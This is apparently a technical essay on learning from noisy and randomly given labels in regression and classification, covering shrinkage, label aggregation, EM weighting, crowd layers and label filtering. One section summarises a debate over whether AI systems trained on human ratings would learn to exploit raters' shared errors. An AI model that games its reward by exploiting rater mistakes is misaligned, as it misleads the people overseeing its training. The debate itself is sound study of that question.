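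The closest evidence on ratings comes from *KonVid-150k* (2019), a study of how people judge video quality. It trained models on the average of between 1 and 50 votes per video. About five votes gave roughly 92% of the best performance, so most of the benefit of reducing scatter came from the first few votes. But if some voters clicked at random, averaging more votes would not have removed the shrinkage.

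### Pooling labels or keeping them separate

A company with several labels per item can combine them before training or give them all to the network. The identity above shows that averaging them first makes no difference under squared error, but taking a vote or a median does, because it changes the target.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed mathematically whether to combine each example's labels by vote or train on all of them separately. Models trained on combined labels learn more slowly but are robust. Models trained on separate labels learn faster if they correctly describe, or can learn, how people produce labels. Separate labels also make it easier to train a model whose stated probabilities are accurate, because a vote hides how much the annotators disagreed.

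Bertram and colleagues found that majority votes led to faster training in every setting they tried, with similar or better peak performance. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reached a more mixed conclusion in *To Aggregate or Not?*. They compared upper bounds on the error and argued that separate labels are better when noise is high or each item has few labellers.

Their evidence from human annotators supports only half of this. CIFAR-10N has three labels per photograph, about 18% of them wrong. A network trained on the separate labels with cross-entropy reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 89.5% using majority votes. Wei and colleagues report a p-value of 0.71 for the difference between the two approaches and treat it as showing that separate labels are better, but a p-value that high means the test found no real sign of a difference.

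Voting had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels for the same kind of photograph, with fewer than one label in ten wrong. With three labels per photograph, majority votes gave 80.9% and separate labels 76.8%. With 49 labels, the gap narrowed to 0.9 points (81.7% against 80.8%). For ratings, I expect the median to have a larger advantage than this when p is above one half, because it reduces a bias that a classifier can often tolerate.

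### A benchmark for noisy regression

The benchmark by Kim and colleagues is the most useful source on the size of the shortfall on real data, because it compares regression networks trained on clean labels, on corrupted labels, and on corrupted labels with various corrections. On four of its six datasets, the networks predict a person's age from a photograph. On the other two, they predict the price of clothing and the year of a song. The training sets range from 10,467 faces to 273,417 items of clothing, and all are balanced so that no part of the label range dominates.

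Kim and colleagues added the label noise described earlier, which they call "symmetric", to five of the datasets. Neither the paper nor the description published with the code explains how they chose the wrong values. In classification, symmetric noise replaces the true class with a random other one. The natural equivalent for ages would be to replace the true age with a random one from the dataset's range, which is the random-annotator case with m in the middle of the range.

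The faces in the IMDB-Clean set are aged 15 to 66, and guessing the middle age for everyone would give an average error of about 13 years. The uncorrected network trained with 80% symmetric noise had an error of 12.3 years, about what we would expect if its predictions had shrunk most of the way to that middle age.

They also tested Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise on four of the datasets, which helps to separate shrinkage from scatter. In the weaker version, every label received an error with a standard deviation drawn between 1 and 30. The mean squared label error is then about 310, if no labels were cut off at the ends of the scale. The symmetric noise, which replaces 60% of the IMDB-Clean ages with random ones, would give about 260. Yet the network's error rose by 27% with the Gaussian noise and by 53% with the symmetric noise. Errors centred on the truth did less damage for their size, as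 the theory predicts. But a 27% rise is still substantial, so a good part of the damage in these experiments probably comes from scatter and memorisation. The uncorrected network's error also fell in early epochs and then rose as it memorised wrong labels.

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, ConFrag, tries to find the correct labels and train only on those. It divides the label range into four parts and pairs parts that are far apart. For each pair, a small network learns to tell which of the two parts an item belongs to. ConFrag tends to keep a label if these networks agree that the item belongs near it. For two of the age datasets, the average errors in years were:

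| Symmetric noise | AFAD, uncorrected | AFAD, ConFrag | IMDB-Clean, uncorrected | IMDB-Clean, ConFrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean-trained) | 4.3 | – | 7.0 | – |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 60% | 5.7 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |

At 40% noise, ConFrag closed about three-fifths of the gap to clean training on both sets of faces, and more on song years, where it cut the excess error from 18% to 5%. At 80% noise, most of the gap remained on both sets of faces.

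Kim and colleagues also adapted 14 existing methods as alternatives to ConFrag. With 80% noise on IMDB-Clean, 12 of them had a higher error than the network with no correction. The sixth dataset, IMDB-WIKI, contains real errors from automatic web crawling. ConFrag reduced the average error there only from 7.2 to 7.0 years, and a version of it that trains two networks together reduced it to 6.6.

Kim and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include the simple rescaling described above. The closest method they tested was a loss correction for ordered categories, which didn't work even when they gave it the actual noise rate. If their symmetric noise does replace labels at random, dividing by p would be an easy baseline to add, and it would show how much of the remaining gap comes from shrinkage.

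## Why do classification experiments report that networks ignore label noise?

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which class it gives the highest probability. Random annotators lower the probability it gives the correct class, but they rarely make another class more probable. A classifier can therefore score well after training on labels so poor that a network trained to predict ratings would give nearly the same number for every item.

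### High accuracy from almost random labels

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). They took a set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each, so at α = 10, 1,000 correct labels came with 10,000 random ones. The number of correct labels stayed the same as noise increased, whereas in earlier experiments wrong labels had replaced correct ones. The test images all had correct labels.

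The share of reliable labels in this design is p = 1/(1 + α), which is just under 1% at α = 100. A random label for a handwritten digit is right one time in ten, so on average 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong digits gets 10 labels.

| Images | α | Labels naming the true class | Labels naming each wrong class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
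| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes. These results are for the best network on each dataset, and simpler networks did worse. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40% accuracy on MNIST at α = 100.

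A rating network trained with squared error at p = 1/101 would predict 5.04 for an item that deserves a 9 and 4.97 for one that deserves a 2.

Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, so each image appeared once with its correct label and about α times with a random one. No network can reproduce a hundred conflicting labels for one picture, which rules out the kind of memorisation described earlier. At α = 100, choosing each picture's most common label would give the true digit for only about 16% of the pictures, so the network must have pooled labels across many similar ones. In a smaller test, they put the random labels on new images, and the results were essentially the same.

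In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues gave each MNIST image a single label and corrupted some of the labels once, before training began, so repeated passes over the data couldn't average the errors away. A wrong label was equally likely to be any of the nine other digits.

| Wrong training labels | Reliable share p | Error on correctly labelled test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.01% |
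| 50% | 0.44 | 2.29% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 8.23% |

The error eventually rose steeply as the labels became even less reliable. The network had at most about one weight per training image, which limited how many wrong labels it could memorise.

The result at 80% is hard to reconcile with that of Bertram and colleagues, whose networks did no better than chance on single labels with the same digits and noise. The difference is most likely due to training settings. Guan and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the step size), and Rolnick and colleagues chose the best of several rates at each noise level and found that noisier labels generally needed smaller steps. A company would also have to tune the learning rate, ideally with some labels it can trust.

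### Why the right class stays on top

The networks can learn the conditional mean, just as a rating network does, and still give the right answer without identifying which labels are random.

To see why, write each label as a list of K numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The average of many such lists is the share of labels that each class receives. Squared error and cross-entropy are both lowest when the network outputs these shares. If c_k is the share of reliable labels that name class k, and random annotators choose evenly among the K classes, the share of all labels is

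$$q_k = p\,c_k + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

This is the earlier shrinkage formula, with 1/K in place of the random annotators' average rating. It multiplies every entry by p and adds the same amount to each, so the largest entry stays the largest.

For a picture that every reliable annotator reads as a 9, a network that has learned these shares would output:

| Reliable share p | Probability of 9 | Probability of each other digit | Most probable digit | Average digit |
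|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 9 | 9.00 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 3% | 9 | 7.65 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% | 9 | 5.85 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9% | 9 | 4.95 |
| 1/101 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 9 | 4.54 |

The last two columns come from the same probabilities. As with the binned ratings described earlier, the most probable digit is correct, but averaging the digits weighted by those probabilities gives the full shrinkage.

Classification is also less affected when annotators are more careful with some items than with others. A classifier compares the classes for a single item, which all share that item's p, so variation in p between items doesn't change the order of the classes. It can change the order in a ranking of reviews, which compares different items.

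### The confidence that accuracy doesn't measure

With ten classes and p = 0.7, the network in this example gives its answer a probability of 73%, although the answer is right every time. Accuracy doesn't measure this, but people often use the probabilities themselves. Suppose a company lets its classifier handle an item alone only if the top probability is at least 90%. With this network, every item would go to a human reviewer.

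As with ratings, the company can undo the shrinkage if it knows p:

$$c_k = \frac{q_k - (1-p)/K}{p}$$

The correction turns a probability of 73% into (0.73 − 0.03)/0.7 = 1. At p = 1/101, though, it would turn an error of 0.1 percentage points in the network's output into an error of about 10 points.

Label noise is most likely to change the network's answer on ambiguous items. Suppose careful annotators read a badly written digit as a 4 in 60% of cases and as a 9 in the other 40%. At p = 0.3, the network would ideally give 25% to the 4 and 19% to the 9. The 4 still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 6, so a small error in the network's estimates could reverse the order.

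Neither Rolnick and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues measured confidence, so their results don't show whether real networks lose as much confidence as the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the network learns the share of each label. A network that memorises its training labels might instead be overconfident, as Attri and Guth's networks were.

### A theorem with a generous threshold

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned the argument about the largest entry into a theorem. They assumed that each label is wrong with probability w and that all the wrong classes are equally likely. If

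$$w < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

then a suitable classifier trained on the noisy labels approaches the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on clean ones, as the amount of data grows without limit. It doesn't need to know w. The threshold is 50% wrong labels for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

The threshold looks less surprising when written in terms of p, the share of reliable labels. Random annotators are right by chance one time in K, so the share of wrong labels is w = (1 − p)(K − 1)/K. The condition on w is then equivalent to p > 0. With unlimited data, any share of reliable labels is enough.

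A classifier is suitable if it is consistent, meaning that its estimated probabilities converge to the true shares of labels as data accumulates. Priebe and colleagues cite proofs that some neural networks are consistent, including networks that have more weights than training examples and are trained with the right initial weights, step size and number of steps. The copier from the previous sections isn't consistent, so its answers would be wrong about as often as the labels.

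Ordinary networks may do well with noisy labels even without a proof of consistency. Priebe and colleagues did nothing to enforce consistency in their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet accuracy fell very slowly until the noise was close to the threshold. The earlier guarantee by Li and colleagues, which relied on early stopping, covered only up to about 2.8% wrong labels for ten classes.

The assumption that all wrong classes are equally likely matters more. Real random annotators sometimes repeat one answer. If r_k is the share of their answers that go to class k, the true class stays ahead of another class j on a clear-cut item only if

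$$p > (1-p)\,(r_j - r_{\text{true}})$$

If every random annotator always clicks the first option, p must be above 0.5. If half of their clicks go to the first option and the rest are spread evenly over the nine others, p must be above about 0.31. Below these thresholds, the network would give every item from the other nine classes the first option as its label, even with unlimited data.

Ambiguous items suffer sooner. Priebe and colleagues quote an older result for two classes whose labels flip at different rates, a and b, both below one half. A classifier that doesn't know the rates can have an error rate higher than the best possible by a factor of

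$$1 + \frac{2|a-b|}{1-2\max(a,b)}$$

If 10% of one class's labels and 30% of the other's are flipped, the error rate could double, although a task with no ambiguous items would still have no errors.

### Why accuracy still falls

Accuracy fell in all these experiments well before the reliable labels ran out, although adding random labels shouldn't reduce it at all if the largest entry always stays the largest. The most likely reason is limited data. On a clear-cut item, random labels shrink the true class's lead over each other class to p, and with too few labels, chance can erase a small lead.

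If we collect labels for many pictures of the same kind, the true digit leads any particular rival by three standard deviations after about 5 labels at p = 0.7, but only after about 19,000 at α = 100.

Rolnick and colleagues found that, to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. The total number of labels, including the random ones, grew from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The rule found earlier for ratings predicts a factor of about 21, because the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/p² when most labels are random. Past the critical size, accuracy soon levelled off.

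Guan and colleagues estimated what a noisy label is worth from its mutual information with the truth, a measure of how much the label narrows down the true class. For K equally common classes, it is

$$I = \ln K + (1-w)\ln(1-w) + w\,\ln\frac{w}{K-1}$$

For ten classes, a clean label carries 2.3 nats of information, and a label with an 80% chance of being wrong carries 0.044. One clean label is worth about 52 of these noisy ones, so 60,000 noisy labels are worth about 1,148 clean ones. In practice, a network needed about 1,000 clean labels to match the one trained on the noisy labels. If only half the labels are wrong, one clean label is worth about 4.5 noisy ones by the same formula.

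The formula also fits the data of Rolnick and colleagues fairly well. By this formula, their 22,000 labels at α = 10 are equivalent to about 290 clean labels, and their 510,000 labels at α = 50 are equivalent to about 365. These estimates are similar, and the two sets led to the same accuracy, even though the noisier set had more than twenty times as many labels.

The strongest support for the explanation comes from an experiment in which Rolnick and colleagues removed the chance variation altogether. They trained a small network on clean labels, but added a term to the loss equal to the average effect of infinitely many random labels:

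$$-\log \hat y_{\text{true}} - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_k$$

Here ŷ_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. The second term pulls the probabilities towards 1/K, as random annotators would, but without the random variation. Accuracy no longer fell as α increased. At α = 100, the loss is still lowest when the network gives the true digit a probability of only 10.9%, so the network could be nearly as accurate as a model trained on clean labels but far less confident.

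Rolnick and colleagues explain this by saying that random labels make the gradient smaller without changing its direction. This is exactly right while the network gives every class the same probability, because the gradient on its outputs is then p times what clean labels would give. The explanation becomes less accurate as training proceeds, because clean labels keep pushing the true class's probability towards 100%, whereas with mixed labels the gradient disappears once that probability reaches the flattened value.

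They recommend larger batches and lower learning rates for the same reason. At α = 100, a batch of 128 labels averages only about 1.3 guaranteed correct ones, and the other labels push the network in all directions. More of these pushes cancel in a larger batch, and smaller steps spread the averaging over more batches. In their tests, increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 made a network more robust, and the best learning rate fell as the noise rose.

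The effect of random labels also depends on which images carry them. When Rolnick and colleagues put them on images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell about half as much. When they put them on pictures of pure static, accuracy didn't fall at all. This is probably because the network can tell these images from the ones that matter, as with the randomly labelled automobiles described earlier.

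### Random errors and shared errors

All the random annotators so far make different mistakes, so no single wrong answer outnumbers the correct one. Annotators can also share a mistake, for instance by reading a certain style of 1 as a 7. Their labels then depend on the item, so these annotators aren't random in the sense used here.

Suppose 60% of the labels for pictures of a 1 come from annotators who choose digits at random, and the rest are correct. The 1 then gets 46% of the labels and each other digit gets 6%, so a network that learns these shares and outputs the most common label answers 1. If the 60% instead come from annotators who all read the picture as a 7, the 7 gets 60% of the labels and the network answers 7. More training data makes the network more likely to answer 1 in the first case and 7 in the second.

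Rolnick and colleagues tested a milder version at α = 20, where on average 3 of every 21 labels are correct and each wrong digit gets 2. They shifted the random labels towards particular wrong digits until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the true one. In separate runs, they favoured the digits most easily confused with the true one, those least easily confused with it, and digits in a random order. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the true digit and the most common wrong digit were almost equally common. It then dropped to around 50%, which is what a network would score by choosing between the two at random.

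Priebe and colleagues changed each digit's label to the next digit up with a fixed probability, with 9 becoming 0. Each digit then has only one possible wrong label, so the limit falls from 90% wrong labels to 50%. The networks again performed well up to about that point. Above 50%, the wrong label is more common than the true one, so by the same reasoning the network should learn to answer one digit too high.

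Shared errors affect predicted ratings even when only a minority of annotators makes them. If a fifth of annotators rate long reviews 4 points too high, the predictions of a network trained with squared error rise by 0.8 points for those reviews.

### The dispute over human feedback

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, uses the results of Rolnick and colleagues in an argument about training AI systems on human ratings. Doomimir, the pessimist, expects powerful systems to learn to exploit their raters' mistakes, which would be fatal for humanity. Simplicia, the optimist, replies that networks can learn to recognize digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of a catastrophe,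 though she isn't sure the result carries over.

The dialogue originally had twenty wrong labels for every correct one. That is impossible with ten digits, because there are only nine wrong labels and each is rarer than the correct one, so together they can't outnumber it by more than nine to one. At α = 20, some of the noisy labels are correct by chance, so the actual ratio is six to one.

In the discussion that followed, critics cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too. A defender of Simplicia's position answered that Rolnick and colleagues had tested biased errors and found little extra harm. Often mislabelling the same digit in the same way is a regular error, so the defender took Yudkowsky's argument to imply that accuracy should have fallen as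 such errors became more common.

A critic replied that the true label was always the most common one or tied for it. If a fifth of the 1s are labeled 7, a network shown a 1 should give 7 a probability of about 20% and still answer 1. As that share grows, accuracy should hardly change until the two labels are tied, fall to about half at the tie, and drop to nearly zero beyond it. The critic added that this depends on taking the most probable answer. A network that sampled its answers from the same probabilities would already be wrong about 20% of the time when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

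The defender objected that accuracy falls much sooner than this account predicts, including on ImageNet, where the true class is still by far the most likely label. Another participant suggested that the networks might not have had enough data to ignore the noise. The tests with larger training sets and with the chance variation removed support this explanation, at least for MNIST.

The critic seems to be right about the mechanism. The experiments are good evidence that independent errors do little harm to a classifier with enough data, but they provide little evidence about cases where most raters make the same mistake. The results may also not apply to training on human feedback, because a reward model produces a score, and a shared error can distort that score even when well under half of the raters make it.

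This doesn't show that Doomimir's forecast is right. The harm from shared errors depends on how often raters agree on a wrong answer and on what the system does with that answer, and experiments with digits can't measure either. One participant argued that 90% accuracy would be far too low for a powerful system that acts a vast number of times. Another replied that a system able to reflect on its goals might notice a decision that didn't fit them, so its errors wouldn't be independent from one action to the next.

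OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. A weak model's mistakes depend on the item, so they are more like shared human errors than random clicks are. From the published charts, the critic estimated that the weak model was right about 60% of the time on language tasks, and that the strong model agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and 70% of its wrong ones. By these estimates, the strong model would be wrong on 34% of items and would repeat the weak model's mistake on 28% of all items.

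Another participant pointed out that the strong model would have made some of those mistakes anyway, since two models can both fail on a hard item without one copying the other. Agreement with the weak model's mistakes also fell as the strong model grew larger. Finding out how many of the 28 points come from learning the weak model's errors would require counting how many of the same mistakes a strong model makes when trained on clean labels.

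## Can a network learn which labels to distrust?

A network trained with squared error never discounts a label, however implausible it is. It can learn to do so if its loss function allows for random annotators, and it does better still if the training data identifies who gave each label. In the best case, discounting random labels removes the shrinkage entirely and wastes far less of the data than dividing by p does. However, the network may also discount correct but unusual answers.

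### A loss function with two sources

The label model can be turned into a formula for how likely each label is. Suppose the reliable annotators' errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and write u(y) for the density of the random annotators' answers. If the network predicts f(x), the density of a label y is

$$q(y \mid x) = p\,N\big(y;\,f(x),\,\sigma^2\big) + (1-p)\,u(y)$$

where N is the height of the bell curve at y. In the running example, u(y) is 1/10 everywhere on the scale. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label came from a reliable annotator is the first term's share of the total:

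$$w = \frac{p\,N\big(y;\,f(x),\,\sigma^2\big)}{p\,N\big(y;\,f(x),\,\sigma^2\big) + (1-p)\,u(y)}$$

Take a prediction of 9, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.7. For a label of 8.5, the bell curve's height is 0.484, so the reliable term is 0.7 × 0.484 = 0.339. The random term is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which gives w = 0.339/0.369, or about 0.92. Other labels get these weights:

| Label | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 3 |
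|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.006 | practically 0 |

The weight passes one half at about 1.2 points from the prediction.

To train with this model, the company uses −log q as the loss. For each label, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction f is w(y − f)/σ², which is the squared-error term multiplied by the label's weight w. A label of 3 therefore has almost no effect.

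If the model is right, the shrinkage disappears. Multiplying the density of the labels by w leaves only the reliable term, p N, which is symmetric around the true rating, so the pulls cancel exactly when the prediction equals that rating. Random labels that happen to land near 9 keep most of their weight but don't shift the prediction.

Discounting also makes better use of the data than rescaling. When σ = 1, a company that divides by p needs about ten mixed labels to match one reliable label, as calculated earlier. With the two-source loss, it needs about 2.2, based on Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one can estimate the true rating from a label. If the company knew exactly which labels were random, it would still need 1.4. These figures assume that the company knows p, σ and u, and that the fit finds the right answer.

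### Fitting the predictions and the weights in turns

The weights and predictions depend on each other, so expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between updating them. One step computes every label's weight from the current predictions. The next refits the predictions by minimising weighted squared error, and can also update p to the average weight and σ to the typical weighted error.

This works quickly on the ten labels in the earlier table, with σ fixed at 0.5 and p at 0.7. The estimate starts at the plain average of 7.8, rises to 8.9 after the first round and reaches 9.01 after the second.

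But if the fit starts at 3, only the labels 4.2 and 1.7 have noticeable weight. The prediction moves towards 4.2 and stays there, treating one random label as reliable and eight sensible ones as noise. A larger σ at the start prevents this. If σ also starts at 3 and we re-estimate it each round, the prediction goes from the same bad start to 9.0 in about five rounds.

The starting point matters even more for a network, because an untrained one may predict about 5 for every item. With σ = 0.5, training would then ignore nearly every reliable label on the best and worst items. It is safer to train with squared error first, or to start with a large σ.

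A flexible network can also fail in the opposite way. If it has memorised the label 1.7, the gap between label and prediction is zero, and the formula gives that label a weight of 0.95. Once the network fits every label this well, the estimate of σ shrinks towards zero and the likelihood grows without limit. The model then treats every label as reliable. It has to start discounting labels before the network memorises them, and the company should keep σ above some minimum.

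Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings*, fitted a two-source model to 24,132 ratings of how smoothly phone apps ran in short videos. They used linear models instead of a network and started from an ordinary linear fit, but still limited the number of EM updates to prevent overfitting. Three updates for the average rating and one for its spread worked best on held-out data.

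To test the model with annotators they knew to be random, Nguyen and colleagues asked ten workers to pretend to be unreliable and rate a video without watching it. These workers mostly avoided 1 and 5, and chose 3 slightly less often than 2 or 4. The researchers then replaced some of the real ratings with ratings drawn from these fake ones. As the share of unreliable workers rose from 0 to 20%, ordinary regression's predictions quickly got worse, while the two-source model's stayed accurate. This is close to the problem studied here, since the fake ratings don't depend on the video. But unreliable workers gave fake ratings only 80% of the time, so at most about 16% of the labels were random by design.

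### Knowing who gave each label

Either a reliable or a random annotator could give 8.5 to an item that deserves a 9, but a random annotator is much less likely to be accurate across their whole record. In the running example, a random answer lands within 1.2 points of the truth at most 24% of the time. A random annotator therefore has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that close five times in a row, while a reliable annotator with σ = 0.5 has a more than 90% chance.

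A company that records who gave each label can therefore estimate each annotator's reliable share and use it in place of p. If an annotator's estimated reliable share is 2%, the weight of their label of 8.5 falls from 0.92 to 0.09.

Nguyen and colleagues estimated what share of each worker's ratings were reliable. They had only about seven ratings per worker on average, which limits how much they could learn about any one worker. A second version of their model started each worker with ten imaginary ratings, eight of them reliable. It predicted the spread of ratings better but was worse at finding the unreliable workers, probably because the imaginary ratings often outnumbered the real ones.

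A simpler method is to estimate how far each annotator's labels typically fall from the model's predictions, then weight those labels by one over the square of that distance. Ristovski and colleagues alternated between estimating the distances and updating the predictions, much as in EM. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, a model trained on the plain average of three annotators did slightly worse than guessing the mean every time (an R², or share of variation explained, of −0.03). With learned weights, R² was 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a model trained on the true values. Even their "random" annotator was correct on average, so the experiment shows that the weights reduce scatter but doesn't test shrinkage.

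The same weights should nearly remove the shrinkage too. In the running example, suppose each annotator is either always reliable or always random, σ is 0.5, and data is plentiful. Random annotators start with 30% of the weight. They have 3.3% after one round and 0.7% after two, so the prediction for an item that deserves a 9 goes from 7.8 to 8.87 to 8.97. The method works even when only 30% of annotators are reliable, where a median would fail, though it takes more rounds and leaves the random annotators with just under 4% of the weight. Knowing who gave each label helps so much because the random annotators disagree with one another as well as with the reliable ones.

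### The crowd layer

Rodrigues and Pereira (2018), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, built this idea into the network itself. The network produces one shared prediction μ(x) for each item. An extra layer, which they call a crowd layer, turns it into a guess at what each annotator r would answer:

$$\hat y_r(x) = s_r\,\mu(x) + b_r$$

Each annotator r has a scale s_r and an offset b_r. Training adjusts these along with the rest of the network to match the labels each annotator gave. Afterwards the company removes the layer and uses μ(x).

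For a reliable annotator, a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 fit best if μ is the true rating. For a random annotator with mean m and variance s², the expected squared error is

$$s_r^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \big(s_r\,E[\mu] + b_r - m\big)^2 + s^2$$

The first two terms are both zero when s_r = 0 and b_r = m. The layer then predicts the annotator's average answer for every item, which is the best possible prediction. The annotator's effect on the shared prediction is proportional to s_r, so their labels no longer affect it when s_r is zero.

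This works only if the layer has both a scale and an offset for each annotator. If ratings run from 0 to 10 and the layer has only a scale, the best-fitting scale for a random annotator in the running example is 0.75 rather than 0, because the layer has no other way to match an average of 5. An annotator with only an offset keeps their full influence and still pulls predictions towards the average.

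Rodrigues and Pereira tested all three versions on film reviews, using the text to predict a rating from 1 to 10. They trained the network on 1,500 reviews, each rated by about five workers from a paid pool of 137, and tested it on another 3,506 reviews.

| Training method | Average absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the workers' answers | 1.22 | 31% |
| EM with a separate precision for each worker | 1.20 | 33% |
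| Crowd layer, scale only | 1.23 | 31% |
| Crowd layer, scale and offset | 1.16 | 37% |
| Crowd layer, offset only | 1.13 | 39% |
| True ratings | 1.05 | 46% |

The offset-only version did best and closed about half the gap to training on true ratings. This version can't reduce a random annotator's influence, so its success counts slightly against the argument above. It probably did best because most of these workers read the reviews but were consistently generous or harsh. The learned offsets closely matched each worker's actual bias. With about 54 answers per worker, estimating a scale as well may have added more noise than it removed. The experiment provides good evidence that annotator identities help, but little evidence about random annotators.

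### Why the scale needs an anchor

If we halve the shared prediction and double every annotator's scale, the crowd layer predicts exactly the same labels. Both networks therefore have the same training loss, although only one gives usable ratings.

Rodrigues and Pereira deal with this by starting every scale at 1 and every offset at 0. That helps but may leave some of the shrinkage in place. Suppose there are ten annotators, three of them random, and the shared prediction is a single weight a times the true rating, with all ratings measured from 5. If a starts at zero and everything follows gradient flow, a² minus the sum of the squared scales stays constant, so we can work out where training ends. The random annotators' scales correctly fall to 0, but the reliable annotators' scales rise to 1.23 and a reaches only 0.81. The layer predicts the reliable labels perfectly, since 1.23 × 0.81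 ≈ 1, but the shared prediction for an item whose true rating is 9 is 8.2.

The remedy is to fix one trusted annotator's scale at 1 and offset at 0. The shared prediction must then match that person's ratings, and everyone else's parameters adjust accordingly. If no annotator is trusted in advance, a few expert ratings can correct the final scale, as described earlier.

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* that in classification too, infinitely many combinations of classifier and annotator model fit the labels equally well. They add a penalty that favours the combination in which annotators are as unreliable as the data allow. They prove that this selects the right combination if the model matches each annotator's labels and, averaged over annotators, correct labels outnumber each kind of mistake.

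They also tested their method with only one label per image. On CIFAR-10, with four simulated annotators who were right 45% of the time on average, it reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for ordinary training and 53.4% for EM. Accuracy without the penalty was still 76.3%, so most of the benefit came from modelling the annotators. In a similar test on handwritten digits, EM estimated that every annotator was perfect, which made it equivalent to ordinary training.

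### Dropping the labels that stay hard to fit

Many companies don't know who gave which label, but they can still find labels that are likely to be wrong, because networks tend to learn shared patterns before individual random labels. A label that the network still fits badly after the first few epochs is more likely to be wrong, so the company can drop it or give it less weight. Co-teaching, a well-known version of this method, trains two networks at once, and each chooses the low-loss examples that the other learns from.

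Most of these methods come from classification, where a wrong label names a different class. In regression, a random rating can land close to the truth and look good, which does little harm. A bigger problem is that correct ratings at the ends of the scale can look wrong, because the network's early predictions all fall too close to the middle.

Suppose a network is halfway through training and predicts 6.4 for an item whose true rating is 9. The company drops the 30% of labels that the network fits worst. If true ratings are spread evenly and reliable annotators make no errors, this discards 22% of the reliable labels and keeps 51% of the random ones. The discarded reliable labels are all those for items with true ratings above 8.9 or below 1.1. Those items keep only random labels, so the network would not learn the true ratings of the company's best reviews.

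If the company waits until the predictions have settled at their shrunken values, it loses 11% of the reliable labels and keeps 27% of the random ones. But waiting gives a large network time to memorise the labels.

Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, ran into a similar difficulty. Their networks locate the joints of premature babies in video, using data in which doctors had marked 12 joints in each of 7,563 frames. The team corrupted between 10% and 40% of the marks, either by shifting them slightly in a random direction or by swapping left and right. During training, they recorded the loss for every mark at every epoch. They then clustered the marks into two groups, based on how much each mark's loss changed and when it reached its lowest point.

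With an ordinary regression loss, this method found shifted marks with an F1 score of 0.56 to 0.67. (F1 is 1 if the method flags every wrong mark and no correct ones.) The main weakness was that correct marks on blurred or hidden joints also had high, unstable losses. The October 2026 study therefore used a classifier that received the marked position and predicted which joint was there. F1 rose to between 0.90 and 0.91 for shifted marks. For swapped marks, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.89, compared with 0.51 to 0.86 with the regression loss.

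The classifier had a different design and different inputs, so the change in loss function may not explain the whole improvement. ConFrag, described earlier, also uses classifiers to check regression labels, which makes the general approach more plausible.

Cardinale and colleagues then checked whether removing the flagged marks helped a regression network on COCO, a varied collection of photographs of people. They shifted some of the marks and measured accuracy on clean test images:

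| Shifted marks | F1 for finding them | Accuracy, all marks kept | Accuracy, flagged marks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.522 | 0.573 |

At 10%, filtering made the network worse. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it flags too many correct marks when few are wrong. Known spammers made up 15% and 19% of annotators in two real datasets. A company with so few random annotators could easily lose more from careless filtering than it gains.

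Neither kind of corruption matches random annotators, because the shifts centre on the true position and a swapped mark still depends on the picture. A mark placed anywhere at random would probably be easier to find than a small shift, but the study didn't test this.

### Correcting labels as well as discounting them

Dual-Granularity Learning, or GRAIN (Guo et al., November 2026), is designed to repair labels instead of only dropping them. One network produces three outputs from the same features: a predicted value, a probability for each bin of values, and an estimate of how far the item's label is from the truth.

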